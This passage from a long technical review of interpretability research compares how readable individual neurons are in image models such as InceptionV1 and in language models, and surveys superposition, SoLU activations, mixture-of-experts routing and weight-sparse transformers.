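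They also worked out how the neurons detect curves. Each detector has positive weights from earlier detectors with similar orientations, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. When the researchers set weights by hand to follow this pattern, they reproduced much of the neurons' behaviour. They conceded that the neurons might still respond to a second, rare kind of image. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, reports such neurons in every vision model its authors explored in detail.

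Neurons in later layers were much harder to read. Neuron 4e:55 (neuron 55 of layer mixed4e) fired on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues insisted that these shared no feature that the neuron could be detecting. According to 高, researchers at the time thought that only about 5 per cent of neurons in the last layer were readable.

### Frequent shapes and rare phrases

Elhage and colleagues explained the difference by how often features occur, since rarer features were more likely to share neurons in their toy models. Early visual features are few and very common. Almost any photograph contains edges at many angles, and a few dozen detectors can cover those angles. Language has an enormous number of features, such as particular people, places and phrases, and most of them are very rare. This also explains why neurons become harder to read in the later layers of InceptionV1,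 which detect more specific things. A dog's head facing left is much rarer than an edge.

In the language models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, superposition was greatest in the early layers, the opposite of the pattern in image models. This contradicts the rule that neurons get harder to read with depth, but it supports the rarity account. The early layers of a language model have to recognise a huge number of rare word combinations, while the early layers of an image model mostly handle a small set of edges, curves and textures.

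The idea that early vision features get their own neurons because they are common is weaker than it sounds. Most positions in a photograph show background or something else that a given detector ignores. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found that most positions produced only small activations. If a curve of one orientation is present at 1 per cent of positions, its neuron fires about eight times per photograph. But in the toy copying network, features that rare all share neurons. If the features explain why early vision neurons are easy to read, it is probably more because there are few features per neuron than because each one is common.

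### A cleaner InceptionV1

The messy late layers were the main evidence that neurons become harder to interpret with depth, and Cammarata now attributes this to the network's design. He trained versions of InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. In the last layer, where he and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons, he judged 99 to 100 per cent to be easily interpretable. When he retrained the original design, the deep layers were messy again.

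This is a serious problem for the idea that rarity explains InceptionV1's late layers. The photographs and categories were the same, so cats and cars were just as frequent as before, and the network was no larger.

A different design could still change how many features a layer has to represent. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so every layer must use some of its neurons to pass along features that later layers need, even those that need no further computation. A residual connection would carry these features forward and free the neurons for features that do need computation. The late layers of InceptionV1 may therefore have had more features than neurons after all, because of how the layers were connected.

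Cammarata's other results are evidence against crowding. He trained the improved network at sizes spanning a factor of 300 and found it broadly legible at every size. (The figure of 99 to 100 per cent is for the last layer at the original size.) The small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If features shared neurons simply because they rarely occurred together, the small versions should have mixed cars with something unrelated.

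高 describes an even harsher test on the original mixed3b, which has no residual stream to carry information around the layer. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced several earlier types.

Features that always occurred together merged in the toy models too. Curves at neighbouring angles are similar inputs with similar uses, so using one neuron for all of them loses relatively little. But a network can also keep its neurons readable by dropping features, as the linear toy model does, so readable neurons in a narrowed layer are impressive only to the extent that the network still classifies well.

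The last layer of an image classifier is also an unusually easy place to find clean neurons. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 channels for 1,000 categories, so each category could have its own channel. GPT-2 medium has about 50,000 tokens and 4,096 neurons in its last MLP layer, or about 12 tokens per neuron. Even if every channel in the classifier's last layer were clean, we would not expect the same of the language model's neurons.

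All of these results depend on Cammarata's own judgement of what is legible. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

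### Two famous examples, reread

Cammarata also thinks that he and his colleagues misread the examples that made superposition famous. He now thinks the neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. The things that activate it include a fox's pointed face, flames, the pointed front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round objects, such as balls and wheels, produce its most negative values. Since InceptionV1 uses ReLU, later layers never receive these negative values, but they still help to show what pattern the neuron's weights match.

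The old reading relied on feature visualisation, which optimises an image until it activates a neuron strongly. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, and 高 explains that the optimiser tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's new version constrains the optimiser to follow the way real images activate the neuron.

A V shape is a plausible link between a cat's face and a car's front, but Olah and colleagues had specifically ruled out a hidden common feature, and a new interpretation also has to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs. The test that worked for the curve detectors could be used here too. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, plain drawings of a V at the right angle and size should activate it, and a cat's face with a rounded outline should activate it much less.

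The other example is a circuit in which a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues saw this neuron's signal spread across several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons to save space, and that later layers could recover it because cars and dogs rarely appear together. They named this superposition.

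Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He and his colleagues used AI agents to trace the signals and to cut connections one at a time. 高 reports that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which can be cars as well as dogs. The signal then goes to separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs.

If this holds up, the car and the dog share a neuron because they share a property, and the neuron is not polysemantic. The claim that nothing reads the combination matters most, because storing a feature in a combination of neurons is pointless unless some later neuron recovers it. Others can easily check this claim, since the network's weights are public. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he and his colleagues ever showed, and that he knows of no other published one with the right shape.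 Even if the best-known example is wrong, the rest of the network may still contain superposition.

### When many people do the judging

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured readability by testing crowd workers instead of relying on an expert's opinion. They picked 767 units at random from nine image models and recruited the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit, a worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. About 30 people judged each unit, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

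Workers were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model when the examples were real photographs. If they guessed whenever they did not understand a unit, they understood it in about 60 per cent of cases. Images made by feature visualisation helped less than real photographs did, which supports Cammarata's distrust of the older visualisations.

The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. Neither a larger model nor a larger training set made units more readable. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought scale might help, because a larger model has more units to dedicate to single features. Cammarata also found that size mattered little, though he found networks of every size readable.

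The two studies disagree about newer architectures. ConvNeXt and ViT (a transformer for images), the newest architectures in the human study, scored below GoogLeNet, but 高 reports that more than 99 per cent of ConvNeXt's last-layer neurons are readable. The choice of units may explain part of the disagreement. Zimmermann and colleagues took only the outputs of GoogLeNet's main blocks, but from the other convolutional networks they also took units from normalisation layers and the sums after skip connections, which are the image-model equivalent of a residual stream. These sums have no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect their individual coordinates to be meaningful. This can't explain ViT's low score, because the researchers took only its feedforward layers, the equivalent of the MLP layers in a language model.

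The human study also found little evidence that readability declines with depth. In most of the models, a layer's position was a poor predictor of how readable its units were. The exceptions were two models trained on 400 million images with captions, where later layers were more readable. Units that were active on fewer images were neither easier nor harder to read. This is only weak evidence about the rarity account, though, because a neuron can fire rarely when it serves one rare feature and more often when it serves several.

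A score of 80 per cent also doesn't measure how many different things a unit responds to. If a neuron fires on both cats and cars, the nine strong examples would include both, and a worker who noticed this would choose correctly whichever of the two the new photograph showed. A neuron that responds only to V shapes might score worse, because many people would look for a type of object rather than an outline.

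### Does a picture flatter a neuron?

A person can look over nine photographs in a few seconds, so it is easy to overestimate how well they have understood a neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on two of their models by making the task slightly harder. They replaced the most and least activating photographs in the collection with less extreme ones, starting at around the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply with real photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. The units people understood best in the easy version didn't necessarily stay readable in the harder one.

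So image neurons look clear at least partly because people look at the examples that activate them most strongly. The same thing happens with text, as the BERT neuron for song titles showed, but it takes a reader more effort to form any impression, even a false one, from a set of passages.

Automatic labels avoid this problem. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared each unit's activations with visual concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes, and labelled the unit with the best match. MIT CSAIL's website for the project shows that fewer units match a concept as the axes rotate towards a random set, so the readable neurons are a property of the network and not just of the people looking at it. But Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in language models did better than random axes, so language models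 have some alignment with neurons too.

No one has directly compared the two kinds of model under the same test. The judge model of Tigges and colleagues was right about a language model's neurons 95 per cent of the time, and the figure for image units was 80 per cent. This does not show that the language model is more readable, because the two tests used different judges, descriptions and ways of choosing inputs.

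### Curve detectors that no neuron shows

Even in the early layers of InceptionV1, neurons match single features less neatly than their reputation suggests. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five of these layers and found curve detectors at orientations missing from the family of curve neurons that Olah and colleagues had described. The autoencoders also split a previously unclassified neuron in an earlier layer into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and more complex patterns. They split another neuron, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

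The clearest case was a neuron that fired on curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each angle and one for both. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the feature for both angles grew weaker and the two single-angle features grew stronger. We'd expect this if the neuron combines two features, but the penalty itself could also cause it, because it favors splitting activations up. Gorton presents all of these cases as examples, not as a systematic count.

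Features were also spread over more of the layer than she had assumed. InceptionV1 divides each layer into parallel branches that process patches of different sizes, and an autoencoder trained on all the branches of mixed3b found many features that used several of them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its weight in the branch that contains the curve detectors. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features in superposition across layers.

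Whether the extra curve detectors count as hidden features depends on what a curve feature is. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats orientation as one continuous variable and argues that the neurons and the autoencoder's features are both fragments of it. A simple version shows why. Suppose a network represents a curve at angle θ with two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A detector for angle φ can be a weighted sum of them:

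cos φ × cos θ + sin φ × sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

With a threshold of 0.7, this detector fires on curves within about 45 degrees of φ. Detectors for any number of angles can use the same two numbers. If a layer has neurons for 0 and 45 degrees, an autoencoder that adds a detector for 22.5 degrees has divided the same variable more finely, rather than found a feature that the network had packed in with unrelated ones.

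The same idea may explain neurons with two preferred angles. Because cos 2θ and sin 2θ repeat every 180 degrees, a neuron that depends only on them fires equally on curves facing opposite ways. *Structuring Sparsity* found some curve neurons in InceptionV1 that do this. If Gorton's double neuron prefers opposite angles, it could be one of them, and would then have a single job.

Cammarata is more sceptical of the autoencoders. According to 高, he found that their features responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did, although the method is supposed to make features narrower. In Gorton's examples, by contrast, the features were more precise than the neurons. Both may be right about the features they looked at, but only a count over whole layers could show which case is typical.

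### How much of the gap is real?

The gap looked enormous in 2023 partly because the comparison was uneven. The image evidence came from the best-studied layers of a small network, on which Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours, while the language evidence came from automatic explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and one person's ratings of a model with a single block. Cammarata's recent figures, which come from much the same tools and the same judge, are far closer. About 90 per cent of neuron poles in a large language model have one main job, and 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the last layer of an improved InceptionV1 are readable. These figures still aren't directly comparable, because having one main job is a stricter requirement than being easy to interpret, and the second figure is for the layer where an image classifier has the fewest features to represent. Most of the old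 gap probably came from tools, effort and the age of the language models.

A smaller gap probably remains in the early layers. There, an image model has to recognise a few dozen edge angles, while a language model has to recognise a huge number of names and phrases, and no retraining experiment has addressed this difference. Gurnee and colleagues found the most mixing in the early layers of language models.

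A fair test would give the same judges matched layers from an image model and a language model, with both strong and moderate activations. It would be affordable. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. At that rate, 30 judgements for each of the 1,024 neurons in InceptionV1's last layer would cost about $3,700, and testing the last layer of Cammarata's improved version would cost the same.

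## Do more neurons or sparser wiring produce more dedicated neurons?

Changing one property of a network and retraining it gives better evidence about why neurons mix features than comparing image models with language models, which differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. According to the capacity explanation, features share neurons because a layer has fewer neurons than useful features. A network with more neurons should then mix features less. A network designed to discourage sharing should also mix them less, although it may predict text less well.

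### Adding neurons

Chess is convenient for testing this because the state of the board supplies a list of features in advance. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) trained language models on chess game records and measured how well the neurons of one MLP layer matched properties of the board. The match was better in wider MLP layers and in layers with fewer neurons active at once.

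Both results fit the capacity explanation. But the score depends on the best match for each property, and a wider layer has more neurons to choose from, so the score would rise a little even if the typical neuron were no more dedicated. In ordinary networks, size has had mixed effects. Features relied on fewer neurons in larger Pythia models on average, but not in every case, and Cammarata found his retrained image networks readable at every size.

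### Penalising activity

Elhage and colleagues stopped features from sharing neurons in their toy models without adding neurons, by putting an L1 penalty on the hidden activations during training. The models then made larger errors. Elhage and colleagues interpret the penalty as removing features below some level of importance, especially those that don't line up with a neuron.

A short calculation shows why. Take a feature with importance I that is active on a fraction p of inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dropping it adds Ip/3 to the loss. Giving it a neuron at full strength costs λp/2 in penalty, because its average value when active is 1/2. Storing the feature is therefore worthwhile only if

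I > 1.5λ

The density cancels out, so the penalty doesn't affect rare features differently from common ones. Spreading the feature evenly over four neurons doubles the penalty, which raises the threshold to 3λ.

The penalty thus removes sharing partly by making the network drop features, which increases the loss more than sharing does when features are sparse. At a density of 0.1, dropping one of two equally important features adds ten times as much loss as letting them share a dimension.

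Language models respond less predictably. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) applied an L1 penalty to MLP activations. At the recommended strength, over 30 per cent of neurons stayed inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens, with no evident harm to performance on later tasks. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) found that an L1 penalty alone produced little sparsity and harmed predictions more than the paper's own method did at the same strength.

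A model that can do without a third of its neurons probably wasn't short of them. But a silent neuron may still be useful. A neuron dedicated to something that occurs once in ten million tokens would be silent in about nine steps out of ten.

### Softmax linear units

The best-known attempt to design cleaner neurons into a language model dates from June 2022, a few months before the toy models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one that makes the neurons of a layer compete:

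SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest share going to the largest input. In a layer of four neurons, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged. It turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

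Models with the SoLU activation function predicted text about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the performance loss was greatest in the larger models. Adding layer normalisation after the SoLU recovered the loss. With that addition, models from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Three of the researchers judged whether neurons were interpretable, using 60 from each model, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to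 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so part of the improvement did not come from competition between neurons.

The gain was most useful in the first MLP layer, where the researchers had previously made almost no progress. In the early layers of SoLU models, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

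#### Features in the weak activations

The normalisation that restored performance also let mixed features back in. When SoLU shrinks a spread-out pattern, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it again. Later layers receive the enlarged pattern, but the researchers had examined the neurons before this step.

They therefore compared activations of all sizes before and after the normalisation. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. A researcher sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words after the normalisation than before it. He knew which examples came from before and which from after, so bias is possible, but he thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact. The researchers suggest that some features in SoLU models line up with neurons and dominate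 whenever they are present, while the rest are represented by the small activations that remain.

They also counted the recovery in performance as moderate evidence that models benefit from superposition. This inference is weaker, because a softmax also suppresses clean neurons. If 16 clean neurons fire equally strongly, each can get at most a sixteenth of the total, and text often requires many features at once. Some of the lost performance may have come from this limit on how many neurons could fire together. The unrelated weak activations are better evidence, since they show the mixing directly.

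SoLU is now mostly of historical interest. In a later note on the paper, the researchers became pessimistic about their test, because a neuron that looks clean (responds to a single feature) when it fires strongly may not be clean overall, especially when the design rewards clean strong activations. By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the same company had turned to sparse autoencoders, which don't change the model. Arora and colleagues have since found that ordinary MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from autoencoders.

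### When idle neurons cost nothing

*Toy Models of Superposition* makes another prediction, which depends on what limits a network's size. In an ordinary MLP layer, every neuron takes the same computation on every token, whether or not it fires. A neuron dedicated to German is inactive on French text, and sharing it with other features uses computation that would otherwise be wasted.

Suppose instead that a neuron used resources only when it fired. If ten independent features were each active on 1 per cent of tokens, ten dedicated neurons would fire a total of 10 times per 100 tokens on average, and a single neuron shared by all ten would fire about 9.6 times. The shared neuron fires slightly less often only because two or more features are sometimes active on the same token, and those are the tokens on which sharing causes errors. Elhage and colleagues concluded that sharing would probably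 not be the best arrangement in such a network.

Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of the computation spent on inactive neurons. If the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, the layer has 16 times as many neurons as it runs. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected features to share neurons less in these models. They considered the ideal case, in which a model skips every inactive neuron, too optimistic because a mixture of experts can skip only whole experts. It still computes every neuron inside a chosen expert, whether or not that neuron fires.

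Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea by dividing the storage model into experts. Each model had 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The undivided model stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell towards one as the number of experts rose from 4 to 10 to 20. The undivided model also had the lowest loss at every density, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The comparison favoured the undivided model because it used all 20 dimensions on every input, while the divided models used four or five.

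More dimensions didn't guarantee dedicated ones. In another experiment, a model had 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each. With ordinary random starting weights, 46 per cent of the experts still gave no feature a dimension of its own, and 39 per cent gave one to a single feature. This is probably because the router sent each input to one expert, which had to rebuild all the active features alone, so every expert needed some version of the features that the others also handled. These models have no privileged basis either, so the results are about dimensions, not neurons.

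### Inside the experts of real models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (*The Expert Strikes Back*, 2026) looked for dedicated neurons in 12 dense and mixture-of-experts language models. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, code and LaTeX, with the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues, and compared models that use similar numbers of parameters per token. A single neuron from an expert often identified a concept almost perfectly, while the best single neuron in a dense model often did badly. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo model, which uses 7 billion. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, had neurons less cleanly dedicated to single concepts than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

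The trend with sparser routing matches the prediction, but the method favours experts in two ways. The researchers trained probes on every expert in every layer and kept the best, so a model with 64 experts per layer had 64 chances per layer where a dense model had one. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router sent to it, so the router may have done some of the separating, as in inneratom-ai's k-means check.

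If the routers do much of the separating, the tokens each expert receives matter. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoder features to predict which tokens reach each expert. It took the 20 most predictive features per expert and sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one subject should have its 20 features in one cluster. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for 20 random features.

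Lasy and colleagues explain this by applying the argument for superposition to experts, which can hold unrelated subjects with little interference. Training also pushes the router to use all experts about equally, so when a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each one over many experts. The evidence is clear that experts don't specialize in one subject, but requiring an expert's features to form one cluster is a harsh standard, because even twenty narrow features of medical text might well fall into several clusters.

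Herbst and colleagues viewed the same model more favourably. They described experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing LaTeX brackets, and most of their automatic descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 at picking out passages that activated the expert. But they generated each description from the 20 passages that produced the expert's largest outputs. Choosing examples with strong activations made neurons look more specialised than they were, and the same may be true of experts.

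*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that single experts respond to unrelated things, but tokens that pass through the same sequence of experts usually have something in common. One path in gpt-oss-20b collected words for "overseas" in English and Chinese. The path covers nine layers with 32 experts each, which allows about 35 trillion sequences, so tokens on the same path should be alike. It is more informative that these groups contained different words with the same function. Grouping tokens by the part of the residual stream that the router can read gave an average of 4.3 distinct tokens in a sample of ten. Grouping by the part it can't read gave 1.1, mostly the same token repeated.

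Specialised neurons can also exist inside mixed experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six models by how much they added to the residual stream on text from fields such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same field shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. Routing to the same experts doesn't fully explain the overlap, because the same neurons within each expert recurred more often than random picks from that expert would. But a whole field is a broad feature, so a neuron that fires only on medicine could still respond to both anatomy and billing.

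### Cutting most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the wiring sparser by training small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited nonzero activations to about a quarter at each point.

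With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over many neurons uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. The limit on connections also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it normally lacks, because rotating the stream would make zero weights nonzero and break the limit.

#### Finding and measuring circuits

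Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. A circuit's nodes could be neurons, attention channels, or reads and writes on single coordinates of the residual stream. They used a second round of training to choose which nodes to keep, balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes, and froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

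On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer help produce one signal for an opening quotation mark and another whose sign gives the mark's type. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the string ends.

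Some nodes in these circuits responded to only one thing across the whole training set, but others didn't. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other work, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little sharing may always help, or that avoiding it would take millions of units per layer rather than the thousands in their models.

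A small circuit also doesn't prove that the full model works the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computation. This could happen because the search rewards any set of nodes that gets the task right while everything else is frozen. At least one circuit did lead to a correct prediction about the full model. It judged how deeply nested a list was by averaging a signal over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model leave out a closing bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

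*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single weights instead of circuits. Many nonzero weights in sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's tests, far more than in dense models, including Pythia-70m.

#### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the strongest models, and had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

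Their experiments on size come closest to directly testing the capacity explanation in a language model. When they removed more weights from a model of fixed size, circuits shrank but predictions got worse. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, circuits shrank and predictions improved. Extra units thus reduced the mixing of features without extra connections, as the explanation predicts, although circuit size only indirectly measures how many features a neuron represents.

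### Separated, dropped or moved

The interventions differ in what became of the features that would have shared neurons:

| Intervention | What happened to the mixing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty in toy models | Removed, partly by dropping features | Higher loss |
| SoLU alone | Reduced, at least in strong activations | Like making the model 30 to 50 per cent smaller |
| SoLU with normalisation | Moved into weak activations | Almost none |
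| Mixture of experts | Reduced in toy models; in real ones, partly moved to the experts | Higher loss in toy models, less so with more experts |
| Sparse weights | Mostly separated, with some sharing left | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

Sparse weights seem most likely to separate features, and SoLU with normalisation is the clearest case of mixing that moves elsewhere in the network. Whether mixture-of-experts models separate features matters most in practice, because developers already use them for efficiency and any separation would be an added benefit. The trend with sparser routing suggests that they do separate some features, but a neuron can also appear dedicated within an expert simply because the router sends inputs with its other features to different experts.
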